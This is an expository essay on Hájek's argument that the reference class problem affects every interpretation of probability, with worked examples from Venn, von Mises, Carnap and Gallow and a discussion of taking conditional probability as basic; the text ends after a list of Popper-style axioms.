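# Alan Hájek's "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too"

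## The problem and why it was held against frequentism

"The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too", by Alan Hájek (*Synthese*, 2007), concerns an old difficulty in the philosophy of probability. The logician John Venn illustrated it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) with an imaginary man, John Smith, who is fifty and wants to know the probability that he will live to sixty-one. If eight in ten men of fifty live another eleven years, his probability seems to be 0.8. But Smith is also English and has tuberculosis. The survival rate is different among people with tuberculosis, and may be different again among Englishmen. Venn observed that every individual thing has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Nobody can discover by inspecting Smith which class should supply his probability.

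The problem's usual name appears in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) by the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reprints a passage in which Reichenbach says that to find a probability for a single future event, we must first "incorporate the case in a suitable reference class", and that different classes will yield different probabilities. A reference class is the set of cases to which someone assigns an individual case to give it a probability. The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes, which give it different probabilities, and none of them is clearly the right one.

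Most philosophers have treated the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies, and many have thought it fatal. Hájek argues that their own theories face the same problem.

The rival theories of probability start from the same mathematics. In the standard system, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, no probability is below zero, the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probabilities of incompatible events add up. These rules allow anyone to compute new probabilities from old ones, but they do not settle where the old ones come from, except in the trivial cases of 0 and 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, settling that requires an interpretation, an account of what probability statements are about. Hájek examines five such interpretations.

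- Frequentists identify the probability of an attribute with how often it occurs in a class of cases.
- On the classical interpretation, which Laplace championed, a probability is the fraction of equally possible cases in which the event happens.
- On the logical interpretation it is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a hypothesis.
- Propensity theorists take it to be a physical tendency or disposition, such as the tendency of a coin and tossing device to produce heads.
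- For subjectivists it is a person's degree of belief, subject to some standard of rationality.

One more distinction matters throughout. An unconditional probability, P(A), is the probability of A relative to no stated condition. A conditional probability, P(A|B), is the probability of A given B. When a fair die lands, the unconditional probability of a two is 1/6, while the probability of a two given an even number is 1/3. The textbook formula connects them:

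P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero.

For the die, this is 1/6 divided by 1/2. Many authors treat the formula as a definition of conditional probability. Hájek rejects this view, called the ratio analysis.

### Two ways of stating the problem

Let X be the proposition that Smith lives to sixty-one. In its familiar form, the problem is about sets. X has probability p1 when Smith is considered as a member of the set S1 (men of fifty, say), and a different probability, p2, when he is considered as a member of S2 (consumptives). That alone is not paradoxical, since a man can also be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. But the man has a height in centimetres that is the same in both comparisons. People who ask for Smith's probability of survival usually suppose that something similar lies behind p1 and p2, but they run into trouble when they try to say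 what it is.

Hájek also states the problem more generally, without referring to class membership. We want an unconditional probability, P(X), but find only conditional ones, such as P(X|A), P(X|B) and P(X|C). These disagree, and P(X) cannot be recovered from them. The change of wording is important to his argument because it lets the problem arise in theories that do not mention classes. A "class" sounds like something only a collector of statistics would need, but a condition could also be a body of evidence, a list of the possible outcomes or a description of an experimental set-up.

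A reader who remembers some probability theory may suspect that P(X) can be recovered after all, by the law of total probability:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A).

Let A be the proposition that Smith is consumptive, and suppose that the chance of survival is 0.2 given A and 0.8 given not-A. By the law of total probability, P(X), the unconditional probability that he survives, lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and its exact value depends on P(A). But P(A) is also an unconditional probability, and it differs depending on whether Smith is considered as an Englishman, a man of fifty or a patient in a particular waiting room. Applying the law again to find P(A) only introduces another unconditional probability, P(C), which raises the same problem.

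We can't solve the problem by saying that we know Smith is consumptive, so P(A) is 1 and P(X) is 0.2, because we also know that he is English. Call that B. If P(A) and P(B) are both 1, the ratio formula makes P(X|A) and P(X|B) both equal to P(X), and therefore to each other, but the problem began with statistics that differ. The conflicting figures can only come from a probability function that leaves open whether Smith is English or consumptive, and we still don't know P(A) for that function.

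### What is the fact, and what should Smith do?

Hájek divides this puzzle into two problems. The metaphysical problem is what fact, if any, determines the probability of a single proposition such as X. The epistemological problem is which of the many conditional probabilities should guide belief and action.

An answer to either question can leave the other open. Suppose someone showed that there is no such thing as *the* probability that Smith reaches sixty-one, only different probabilities relative to different conditions. That would answer the metaphysical question, but Smith would still have to decide whether to buy an annuity, and the price that makes it a good buy depends on which number he uses. Someone could also have a sensible rule for choosing the number but deny that the number is a fact about Smith. Venn held roughly this position. He thought that we substitute an answer about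 "men in his circumstances" for the answer about Smith that we cannot get, and that a man who fits two descriptions may properly be given two values.

An interpretation of probability must meet the demand for guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes Wesley Salmon's criterion of applicability among the standards by which philosophers judge an interpretation. Salmon summed up the criterion in Bishop Butler's saying that probability is "the very guide of life". Mass and length also obey simple additive rules, but probability differs from them largely because it is connected with what it is reasonable to expect, and people form expectations about single cases all the time.

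### Frequencies, actual and limiting

Actual frequentism, one of the two main versions of frequentism, defines the probability of an attribute in a finite class as the proportion of the class's actual members that have it. If 800 of 1,000 fifty-year-old men lived to sixty-one, the probability of doing so, in that class, is 0.8. Without a class, the proportion has no denominator, which is why the reference class problem has always seemed to be a problem for frequentists in particular.

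Venn gave another set of invented figures that shows how far apart the answers can be. In his example, 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with a certain cancer. A man of thirty who lives in India and has the cancer belongs to all three groups. Each statistic is true of its own group, and they conflict only when somebody uses them to estimate this one man's chance of living another year.

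The other version, hypothetical frequentism, replaces the actual proportion with a limit, the value that the relative frequency would approach if the trials went on for ever. Its best-known advocate was the mathematician Richard von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, an address of 1940, among other works. His central notion is the collective (*kollektiv*), an infinite sequence of results in which the relative frequency of each result approaches a limit and the order of the results is random. Von Mises explained randomness using "place selections", which are rules for picking out some of the terms. The decision to keep a term may depend on earlier results, but not on that term's own result or later ones. "Keep only the tosses that follow a tail" is an example. In a collective, place selections do not change the limits, which is the mathematical counterpart of the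 fact that gambling systems do not work. A strictly alternating sequence of heads and tails has a limiting frequency of 1/2 for each, but it is not a collective, because the example rule would select only heads.

To define a probability of death, von Mises took a large group of healthy men of forty and wrote down a one for each who survived his forty-first birthday and a zero for each who did not. The probability of death within the year is the limiting frequency of zeros in an idealised, endless version of this list, and it is a property of the list. Von Mises insisted that a single event has no probability of its own, only one as an element of a well-defined sequence, or "collective". The same event may belong to several collectives and so have several probabilities. For him that was part of how the concept works, much as the physicist's "energy" has a narrower use than the everyday word.

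C. D. Broad (1937), discussing a Mr. Smith who had just turned forty, agreed that on von Mises's definition it is meaningless to ask for Smith's probability of reaching forty-one. But he complained that von Mises had supported the claim with an argument "really relevant to a different point", namely that Smith is an English man, an English human being, a European human being and so on, with different statistics for each. Broad was right that these are separate matters. A single man has no limiting frequency, even if he belongs to only one class. Having many classes becomes a problem for someone who wants to use a class's frequency as the man's probability and must choose among them. So von Mises can answer the metaphysical question by saying that there is no fact about Smith alone for a probability to match, but his theory, taken strictly, then gives Smith no guidance about his own chances.

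Hypothetical frequentists also face a difficulty that actual frequentists do not, because the limit of a relative frequency depends on the order of the cases as well as on which cases there are. If a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails without end, the relative frequency of heads tends to 1/2. But if the same tosses are listed as the first two heads, the first tail, the next two heads, the next tail, and so on, it tends to 2/3. Every toss still appears exactly once, because there are infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. Other orders can give any limit from 0 to 1, or none. A hypothetical frequentist therefore has to choose a sequence as well as a class.

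Von Mises's randomness condition does not prevent us from changing the limiting frequency by reordering the tosses. We can take any random sequence of heads and tails in which the limiting frequency of heads is 2/3, and fill each "heads" place with the next unused head from the original tosses and each "tails" place with the next unused tail. The result is a rearrangement of the original tosses that satisfies the condition. Requiring the tosses to stand in the order in which they happened is reasonable for one coin, but a similar requirement is less obviously right for the deaths of men scattered across a country, many of them on the same day, and it is unclear why the date should affect how probable survival is.

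### The narrowest class

Frequentists who wanted to say something about individuals usually relied on a rule for choosing the reference class. Reichenbach asked whether, for a man of forty with tuberculosis, we should use the death rate among men of forty or the rate among people with tuberculosis. He thought it obvious that we should use "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics" (quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem*), so he would use the figures for men of forty with tuberculosis if good ones existed.

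Venn had already given the reasoning behind this advice. A wide class such as "animals" includes so many creatures unlike Smith that its death rate will mislead us about him. A very narrow class resembles him closely but has few members, and proportions in small groups are unstable. So we keep adding attributes only as long as the gain in resemblance outweighs the loss in numbers.

The rule would fail without the clause about reliable statistics. Von Mises considered the proposal to keep narrowing the class by including more of a person's characteristics. He replied, in a passage that the blog post *von Mises* (2014) reproduces, that the process ends only when "we shall be left finally with this individual alone". In a class with one member, the frequency of survival is either 1 or 0, depending on whether Smith in fact survives. An actual frequentist would therefore know Smith's probability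 of survival only after the outcome, too late to use it for prediction.

Hájek's first complaint is that the rule depends on the word "reliable", which is vague. Records of 100 men leave a typical sampling error of up to about five percentage points, and records of 10,000 reduce that to half a point, but neither figure is a threshold for reliability. Two actuaries with different standards can follow the rule faithfully, stop at different classes and quote Smith different probabilities. This vagueness may be tolerable in practical advice, but it makes the rule useless as an answer to the metaphysical question. If the rule determined what Smith's probability *is*, destroying records could change that probability.

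Two classes may also seem equally narrow but support opposite advice. In Venn's example, residence in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen and benefits nine out of ten consumptives, and a consumptive Englishman must decide whether to go. There are good statistics for both classes but none for consumptive Englishmen, and neither class contains the other. As long as consumptive Englishmen are a small minority of each group, the known proportions are compatible with nearly all of them dying in Madeira or nearly all recovering. Venn remarked that in practice we would go by the lungs and ignore the birthplace. He also saw that this relies on medical knowledge from outside the statistics, so it no longer applies the rule. Reichenbach thought that such cases have no formal solution and that we should collect data on the overlap. That is sound advice for a medical researcher, but not much help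 to a patient who must decide before the data are available.

Hájek's remaining objection is that narrowness may not order the classes at all. In one clear sense, a class is narrower than another if the other includes it, as the class of Englishmen includes consumptive Englishmen. Most pairs of classes can't be compared in this sense. Englishmen and consumptives, for example, merely overlap, and calling them "equally narrow" assumes some other measure. Counting members would provide one, at least for finite classes, but it is a poor guide. Far fewer people were born in the same minute as Smith than are consumptive, but nobody would use the smaller class to judge the health of his lungs. Counting fails altogether for hypothetical frequentists, because every collective is an infinite sequence and none has fewer terms than another. Later writers have tried to repair the rule by requiring relevance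 and adding ways to handle overlapping classes.

Hájek accepts that the reference class problem is serious for frequentists, but he disputes that anyone gains by switching to another interpretation of probability. He argues that the informative versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts each have a reference class problem of their own. Other versions appear to escape it, but he calls these "no-theory theories" because they leave it obscure why probability should guide our inferences and decisions. He then proposes to dissolve the metaphysical problem by treating conditional probability as basic, so that every probability is relative to a condition and there is no unconditional P(X) to look for. He concedes that this leaves the epistemological problem, since Smith would still have to work out which of many conditional probabilities should guide his decision.

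## The argument that the other interpretations share the problem

Hájek examines the rival interpretations in turn and finds in each a counterpart to frequentism's reference class. We have to choose this counterpart before we get a probability, and we could reasonably choose it in more than one way.

### Equal possibilities

To apply the classical interpretation, we have to decide which cases are equally possible. Suppose we know only that a square's side is between 0 and 1 foot long. If we treat equal ranges of length as equally possible, the probability that the side is under half a foot is 1/2. But the square's area is between 0 and 1 square foot, and a side under half a foot means an area under a quarter of a square foot. If we treat equal ranges of area as equally possible, the probability is therefore 1/4. If the square is one face of a cube and we treat equal ranges of volume as equally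 possible, it is 1/8.

The event and our information about it are the same each time. To get a single answer, we must choose a partition, a division of the possibilities into cases that count as equal. Dividing the cases more finely does not help, because finer divisions of length still give 1/2 and finer divisions of area still give 1/4.

A defender of the classical interpretation could restrict it to cases with an obvious partition, such as the six faces of a die. Hájek has some sympathy with this. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he remarked that when a prize lies behind one of three doors, nobody gives the first door a probability of 1/17. Even people who have just renounced the principle of indifference (equal probabilities where the evidence favours no case) say 1/3. But the restricted principle covers little beyond games of chance. Smith's future has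 no obvious partition, since it can be divided into living to sixty-one and dying before then, or into living, dying of consumption and dying of something else.

### Evidence and language

The logical interpretation seems better able to handle the reference class problem, because its advocates made probability relative to evidence from the start. In *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap describes this kind of probability as a logical relation between two sentences, the degree to which one confirms the other.

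Carnap's best-known measure of confirmation, c*, is easy to compute for a language with two names, a and b, and one predicate, F. A state-description specifies, for every individual, whether it is F. A structure-description specifies only how many individuals are F. He gave each structure-description the same weight and divided that weight equally among the state-descriptions that fit it.

| State-description | Number of Fs | Weight under c* |
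|---|---|---|
| Fa and Fb | two | 1/3 |
| Fa and not-Fb | one | 1/6 |
| not-Fa and Fb | one | 1/6 |
| not-Fa and not-Fb | none | 1/3 |

With no evidence, the probability of Fb is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Given Fa, it rises to 2/3, which is 1/3 divided by 1/2. Given not-Fa, it falls to 1/3. If Carnap had given the four state-descriptions equal weights, the probability of Fb would have stayed at 1/2 whatever we learned about a, and nobody could learn from experience.

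So the probability of Fb depends on the evidence, much as Smith's probability depends on the reference class. It also depends on the language. If we add a second predicate, G, that appears in neither the hypothesis nor the evidence, there are four types of individual (F and G, F and not-G, and so on) and ten structure-descriptions for two individuals. Both individuals are F in three of the ten. The probability of Fb given Fa is therefore 3/10 divided by 1/2, or 3/5, down from 2/3.

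Carnap later put c* into a whole family of measures, which differ in the value of a parameter, λ. In the language with one predicate, if n individuals have turned up and k of them were F, the probability that the next one is F is

(k + λ/2) / (n + λ).

Logic alone doesn't select a value for the parameter λ, which sets how many observations the starting value of 1/2 is worth. After a single F, the formula gives 3/4 when λ is 1, 2/3 when λ is 2 (which is c*), and 6/11 when λ is 10. When λ is zero, one F makes the next one certain, and as λ grows without limit, the probability approaches 1/2.

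Carnap did have a rule for choosing the evidence, which was to use all of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he counted this requirement of total evidence as part of the methodology of induction. The logic gives P(H|E) for every E, and a person's fair betting rate on H is P(H|E) when E is all the relevant evidence that person has. Smith should therefore conditionalise on being English, fifty and consumptive together.

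Sober accepts this rule in *Evolutionary Theory and the Reality of Macro Probabilities* and points to a good argument for it from decision theory, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good argued that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision and often raises it. Suppose Smith can make a bet that gains him £10 if he survives and costs him £10 if he dies. He thinks it equally likely that he is consumptive, with a 0.2 chance of survival, or healthy, with a 0.8 chance. Without a lung examination, his overall chance of survival is 0.5 and the bet is worth nothing. If he has his lungs examined first, he will bet only if they are healthy, when the bet is worth £6, so the plan is worth £3 before he knows the result.

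Hájek doubts that "total evidence" picks out anything definite. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "Interpretations of Probability", he imagines having just seen a coin land heads. He has also learned when it landed, how it bounced and what noise it made. He has learned that he learned all this, and that he learned that he learned it. No finite sentence of a Carnapian language can express all of this evidence. Experience may also change our confidence without making any proposition certain, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued. In that case the strongest proposition we are certain of may be a tautology, which brings us back to the probability on no evidence. Hájek adds in the notes to the entry that we want all the *relevant* evidence, but it is unclear how to tell what is relevant without already having probabilities.

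These doubts seem to damage the rule less as advice than as a definition. Smith can make a useful list of what he knows about his health without deciding whether it includes the noise of a coin. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, still defends the view that a hypothesis's overall support is its probability given the total evidence. A more serious limitation is that the rule helps only after we have chosen a probability function. Two people who share all their evidence but use different values of λ can disagree even though both follow the rule.

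### Set-ups and uncaused outcomes

Propensity theorists usually attribute a propensity to a chance set-up, an arrangement that could produce the outcome. A coin spun high into the air may have a propensity of 1/2 to land heads, but the same coin will almost certainly land heads if someone drops it flat, heads up, from a centimetre above the table. One toss also fits many descriptions, such as "a toss", "a toss by this machine" and "a toss by this machine with the spring at this tension", and the propensity may differ between them. Smith's set-up is even harder to identify. It might be his body, his body in an English winter, or his body under the care of a particular doctor.

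Hájek also argues against propensities that rest on symmetry. If nothing causes a coin to land one way rather than the other, then by symmetry heads and tails each have a propensity of 1/2. But the coin can land heads with the portrait pointing roughly north or roughly south. Nothing favours any of the three outcomes heads-north, heads-south and tails, so by the same reasoning each has a propensity of 1/3. The two ways of landing heads then add up to 2/3, not 1/2. The theorist must either make propensities relative to a partition of the outcomes or give up additivity, and with it the claim that propensities are probabilities.

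The obvious reply is to divide tails by orientation too, which gives four outcomes at 1/4 each and returns heads to 1/2. That is surely the better way to count, but it is better because the two sides of the coin are physically symmetric. Someone who relies on that symmetry is no longer deriving the propensities merely from the absence of causes.

### Degrees of belief and experts

Many subjectivists think that a person's degrees of belief should answer to something outside the person. A common way to express this uses an "expert" function, pr, whose values the person is disposed to adopt:

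P(A | pr(A) = x) = x.

If you treat a weather forecaster as an expert about rain and learn only that her forecast is 0.7, you become 0.7 confident of rain. Relative frequency can also serve as an expert. Someone who learns only that eight in ten men of fifty live to sixty-one becomes 0.8 confident that Smith will. When the expert is objective chance, the formula is David Lewis's (1980) Principal Principle. Lewis excluded from the principle people with special evidence about the outcome, such as a trustworthy report from the future.

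The reference class problem arises again when relative frequencies are treated as experts, because a relative frequency needs a class. If the survival rate is 0.8 among men of fifty and 0.2 among consumptives, and Smith belongs to both classes, the two experts give him different probabilities of survival. Chances vary too, since an event can have one chance on Sunday and another on Monday, but they have a natural order of authority. Lewis held, as Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities*, that a later chance comes from an earlier one by conditionalising on everything that happened in between, so Monday's chance already incorporates Sunday's. The survival rates among men of fifty and among consumptives have no such order.

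Gallow proved in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that Smith cannot split the difference in one natural way. The compromise can be stated with two forecasters, Al and Bert, whose forecasts of rain are A and B. You are not certain that the forecasts will agree. If you hear only one of them, you want to adopt it. If you hear both, you want to take a weighted average, with weight w on Al's forecast and 1 − w on Bert's, both weights above zero.

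Suppose you hear only that Al's forecast is a. Your confidence in rain should be the average of what it would be after hearing Bert as well. This gives

a = wa + (1 − w)E(B | A = a),

where E stands for expected value. It follows that E(B | A = a) = a, so you must expect Bert's forecast to equal Al's. By the same reasoning, after hearing only Bert you must expect Al's forecast to equal his. These two facts make E(AB) equal to both E(A²) and E(B²), and therefore

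E((A − B)²) = E(A²) − 2E(AB) + E(B²) = 0.

A square is never negative, so its average can be zero only if you are certain that A = B, and we assumed at the start that you are not.

Gallow describes two ways to avoid the problem. You can stop deferring to a forecaster when you hear only that person's forecast. In his example each forecast is either 1/3 or 2/3, and a reasonable person who averages the two might have a confidence of 5/12 after hearing only Al's forecast of 1/3. Or you can rank the forecasters, so that Al's forecast always overrides Bert's. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extended the impossibility result to a larger class of ways to combine opinions. They also found it odd that, under Gallow's conditions, whether we can trust one expert depends on features of the other.

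The theorem also applies if the survival rates in two of Smith's classes take the place of Al and Bert. If Smith is unsure whether the rates differ, he cannot both adopt a rate when it is the only one he knows and average the two when he knows both. The theorem allows him to rank the classes but does not provide a ranking. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues similarly that in medicine, replacing propensities with credences leaves open which objective considerations should constrain the credences.

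### Are the escape routes empty?

Subjectivists can avoid all this by dropping the experts. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti required only that a person's degrees of belief be coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms. Smith may then be 0.2, 0.8 or 0.999 confident of survival without choosing a reference class. Hájek objects that people have little reason to be guided by such numbers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he pointed out that a coherent person could be certain that a meteor was about to quantum-tunnel through the lecture theatre, as long as they gave zero probability to its not doing so.

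Propensity theorists can also avoid the reference class problem. In his later work, Karl Popper attributed propensities to the whole state of the universe at a time, and David Miller took a similar view. There is only one such state, so nobody has to choose among descriptions of the set-up. But nobody knows that state, and it won't recur, so we can't count its outcomes. We can call whatever number that state determines for Smith's survival a "propensity", but that doesn't explain why Smith should match his confidence to it.

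Hájek calls both of these no-theory theories. The charge is fair to the universal propensities, at least as guides for Smith. It is harder to assess against de Finetti, because a theory can constrain little and still not be empty. Hájek observes in his encyclopedia notes that deductive logic doesn't determine which sentences are true, apart from tautologies and contradictions. Yet nobody concludes that logic is empty. Coherence similarly rules out combinations of beliefs. If Smith is 0.6 confident that he will survive and 0.6 confident that he won't, he will consider £0.60 a fair price for each of two tickets, one paying £1 if he lives and the other £1 if he dies. If he buys both, he will spend £1.20 and is certain to get back only £1. But philosophers want probability to guide our expectations, whereas logicians don't offer logic as a guide to which premises to accept. So coherence is worth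 having, but Smith needs more than that to price an annuity.

A better defence is that experience can correct beliefs that the theory initially leaves unconstrained. Vovk (2023) argues in *Logic of subjective probability* that subjective probabilities can be tested, and defends what he calls Jeffreys's law, that two successful forecasters must make similar forecasts. On this view, a forecaster may begin with any coherent forecasts, but one with wild opinions about meteors will soon have a bad record. This answers the complaint that anything goes, but only for forecasters with long records. Smith's survival or death is a single outcome, which is a poor test of whether 0.8 or 0.2 was the better forecast.

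Bayesians also reply that the influence of a person's starting probabilities fades as evidence accumulates. In the interview Hájek granted that there are theorems showing this, but answered with Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. At any finite stage some influence remains, and he compared it to anchoring, the bias by which an irrelevant number affects people's estimates. At the opposite extreme, the uniqueness thesis holds that each body of evidence permits exactly one degree of belief in each proposition. Hájek thought this was perhaps too demanding, and he described a spectrum of positions in between.

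Easwaran describes an intermediate position held by the philosopher Isaac Levi. On this view, each person has a "confirmational commitment", a standing view about how probable things are given any body of knowledge. Different people may reasonably have different commitments, but Smith's commitment, together with what he knows, settles how confident he should be. The position is therefore permissive but still gives each person a definite answer. However, it gives Smith and his doctor no reason to converge if their commitments differ.

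Sober argues that the standard objective interpretations of probability all fail. He accepts the label "no-theory theory", which Hájek uses as a criticism, for his preferred view that objective probability is a theoretical quantity that, like mass, can't be reduced to anything else. When people using different procedures independently arrive at the same value for an object's mass, their agreement is evidence that the mass belongs to the object. Sober thinks we can have similar evidence for probabilities, and that frequencies are part of it.

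Sober's comparison with mass weakens one half of Hájek's charge. If physicists can use mass without reducing it to something else, the lack of a reduction is not a serious fault in an account of probability. The other half is that these accounts don't explain why probability should guide us, and the comparison doesn't explain this either. But more informative theories have trouble here too. An actual frequentist can define the survival rate among men of fifty exactly and still has to explain why that rate should guide Smith's expectations about himself.

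### One problem or several?

Hájek's argument also depends on the claim that all these relativities are versions of one problem. In its general form, the problem is that we want an unconditional probability, P(X), but find only conditional probabilities that differ from one another. Easwaran objects that most interpretations do not fit this description. He distinguishes the *conditions* in a conditional probability from the *background* that must be in place before there are any probabilities.

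Drawing balls from an urn illustrates the difference between a condition and background. If an urn holds three white balls and seven black ones, and someone draws two without replacement, the probability that the second is black is 7/10. Given that the first is white, it is 7/9. The colour of the first ball is a condition because it is an outcome with a probability. For a frequentist statistician, the contents of the urn are background. They determine the probabilities of the draws, but they have no probability themselves because they are not the result of a repeatable experiment.

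Easwaran classifies chance set-ups in the same way. An experimenter chooses the set-up freely, so no chance is defined for its occurrence. If the set-up were a condition, Bayes's theorem would take us from the probability of the outcome given the set-up to a probability of the set-up given the outcome. Subjective probability also has a background. De Finetti said that every evaluation of probability is conditional on a person's information and on their "mentality or psychology". The mentality is background because, unlike the information, it isn't a proposition that we can conditionalise on.

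Easwaran concludes that every probability is clearly conditional only for actual frequencies. There, the class of consumptives is the same sort of thing as the class of survivors, and we can ask for the proportion of either in the other. In logical probability the evidence is also a condition, but it may be empty, as when Fb had probability 1/2 on no evidence. Someone could treat that value as a genuine unconditional probability.

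Hájek could reply that a broader statement of the problem covers every case: we can classify X in various ways, and its probability changes with the classification. That is true of the square, the language with an extra predicate and the coin with its orientations. But the more broadly we state the problem, the closer it comes to being only that a theory requires some choice from its user, and the less surprising it is that every theory has it. Hájek's own wording is sometimes more cautious, as in the encyclopedia notes, where he calls the reference class problem "analogous" to Carnap's problem about total evidence.

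The remedies differ too. Smith's doctor can collect statistics on consumptive Englishmen, which may end the conflict between the two classes, but a logician can't use statistics about Smith to decide which value of λ to use. The square example is even less like the original problem. The condition that the side is between 0 and 1 foot is already explicit, but the probability of a side under half a foot *given* that condition still has two candidate values, 1/2 and 1/4.

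## Taking conditional probability as basic

In 1997, Hájek used the reference class problem as one of fifteen arguments against actual frequentism. He did not yet think that it affected every interpretation of probability. The only way out he saw for frequentists was to hold that every probability is conditional, which he considered a radical step. In *Conditional Probability Is the Very Guide of Life* (2003), he recommended that step to everyone, taking the problem's appearance in every interpretation as a reason to make conditional probability the fundamental notion.

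In the 2007 paper, Hájek still recommends taking conditional probability as basic, but he now claims that this solves only the metaphysical problem and leaves the epistemological one. He still regarded conditional probability as fundamental in the 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours.

Hájek compares reference classes with the reference frames of physics. A passenger asleep on a train has a speed of zero relative to her carriage, 100 km/h relative to the platform and about 107,000 km/h relative to the Sun. Speed is a relation between a body and a frame, so asking how fast she is moving without specifying a frame is an incomplete question. Similarly, Smith's probability of survival can be 0.8 given that he is fifty and 0.2 given that he is consumptive, without contradiction.

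The comparison has two limits. Physicists can convert a speed in one frame into a speed in another if they know how the frames move relative to each other, but no such rule converts the survival rate among men of fifty into the rate among consumptives. This does little to weaken the metaphysical claim, since many relations have no conversion rules. The second limit matters more to Smith, because his choice of condition can change whether he should buy the annuity. A physicist can choose whichever frame makes the calculation easy, since two trains that collide in one frame collide in all of them.

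### A regress in the denominator

The ratio analysis conflicts with this solution. If P(X|A) is defined as P(X and A) divided by P(A), then conditional probabilities depend on unconditional ones and cannot replace them.

Suppose we use the ratio analysis to find Smith's probability of survival given that he is consumptive. We need the probability that he is consumptive and the probability that he is consumptive and survives, and both are relative to a class. Among men of fifty in his county, they may be 0.04 and 0.008, which gives a ratio of 0.2. Among patients at a chest hospital, they may be 0.5 and 0.15, which gives 0.3. If we then apply the ratio analysis to "the probability that Smith is consumptive, given that he is a man of fifty from this county", we need the probability that he is a man of fifty from this county, which is also relative to some class. The regress stops only at a probability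 that is not relative to anything, and Hájek thinks there are none.

An actual frequentist could stop it by counting. If the county has 40 consumptive men aged fifty and 8 of them survive, the probability of survival in that class is 8/40, whatever the probability that Smith would be among the 40. But this treats the proportion within a class as basic, which is what Hájek proposes.

### Conditions with no usable probability

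Hájek also has a case against the ratio analysis that does not depend on reference classes. He set it out most fully in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003). He concedes that anyone may define the symbol P(A|B) as they please, but argues that the ratio formula is an analysis of a concept we already have, and so can be wrong. People were judging how likely one thing is given another long before Kolmogorov, and philosophers who call the formula a definition still use those everyday judgements in their theories of conditionals, laws and evidence.

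The conditions in his first group of counterexamples have probability zero. In one example, an infinitely fine dart lands at random on the line from 0 to 1, with no part of the line favoured. Given that it lands on either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability that it lands on 1/4 is surely 1/2. But any single point or pair of points has probability zero, so the ratio is 0/0. For the same reason, the ratio analysis does not even yield a probability of 1 that the dart lands on 1/4 given that it lands there.

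Hájek proves that no choice of probability function avoids the awkward cases. In any set of mutually incompatible propositions, at most two can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Every positive real number is at least as large as one of these fractions, so all the propositions with positive real probabilities could be put in a numbered list. But there are too many points where the dart might land to fit in such a list. Uncountably many propositions must therefore have probability zero, an infinitesimal probability, a vague probability or no probability at all. Hájek calls this the Four Horn theorem.

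Some philosophers reply that a rational person gives probability zero only to impossibilities. Hájek points out that ordinary learning breaks this rule. Someone who learns that a die landed odd, and updates in the standard way, gives probability zero to its having landed even, but can still say that the probability of "even", given "even", is 1. The reply is weaker still for objective chances. On Lewis's view, every false proposition has chance zero in a deterministic world, so whether the ratio analysis is adequate would depend on whether physics is deterministic, which is odd for a conceptual analysis.

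Others turn to infinitesimals, which are larger than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If each point has an infinitesimal probability ε, the ratio for the dart is ε/2ε, or 1/2. Hájek objects that nobody can say which number ε is, because mathematicians can prove that systems containing infinitesimals exist but cannot single one out. This objection seems weak in the dart's case, where ε cancels. His better objection is that the usual rule for adding infinitely many probabilities makes no sense for infinitesimals, so saving Kolmogorov's formula this way means giving up one of his axioms.

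Vague probabilities cause trouble for the ratio analysis of conditional probability, even in cases that don't involve infinite precision. A person may have no exact degree of belief that the Democrats will win the next election, yet be exactly 1/2 confident that a fair coin will land heads given that they win, so there are no exact numbers to divide. A defender can say that every way of making the person's opinions precise gives the ratio 1/2. Hájek answers that this is a new analysis, and that it is circular because the precise versions have to fit all of the person's opinions, including the conditional ones.

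The main example in the 2007 paper involves a man called Joe. Given that Joe draws a ball at random from an urn of 90 red and 10 white balls, the probability that he draws a red one is 0.9. But we don't know who Joe is, and Hájek sees no reason why there should be a probability that Joe draws a ball at random from this urn.

Hájek's earlier paper considers two replies to an almost identical case about tossing a coin. The first is that we should assign probability 1/2 to Joe's drawing a ball, since we have no reason to favour either possibility. But by the same reasoning, we should assign 1/2 to his drawing one while whistling "Waltzing Matilda" and 1/2 to his drawing one while singing "The Star-Spangled Banner". He can't do both at once, so these probabilities add up to 1, which makes it certain that he draws a ball. The second reply is that we can know a ratio without knowing its terms,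 as when two children balance on a seesaw and we know that their weights are equal without knowing what they weigh. Hájek answers that the children at least have weights, whereas the probabilities in Joe's ratio may not exist.

Joe's case is closer to Smith's than the dart's is, because the suspicion about Smith was also that the probability in the denominator doesn't exist. The example won't persuade a strict Bayesian who thinks that a rational person has a degree of belief in every proposition, including those about Joe.

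### Axioms that do without the ratio

Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi, among others, wrote axioms that govern conditional probability directly. Pruss (2025), in *The Impossibility of Generating Comparative Probabilities from Primitive Conditional Probabilities*, gives standard axioms in Popper's style. In these axioms, Ω is the set of all possibilities, ∅ is the empty set, which represents an impossibility, and A ∩ B is the event that A and B both happen.

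1. If B is not empty, the probabilities given B obey the ordinary rules: none is negative, the whole set has probability 1, and the probabilities of two incompatible events add up.
2. P(A ∩ B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | A ∩ C).
3. If P(A | B) and P(B | A) are both 1, then P(C | A) = P(C | B) for every C.
4. P(A | ∅) = 1.

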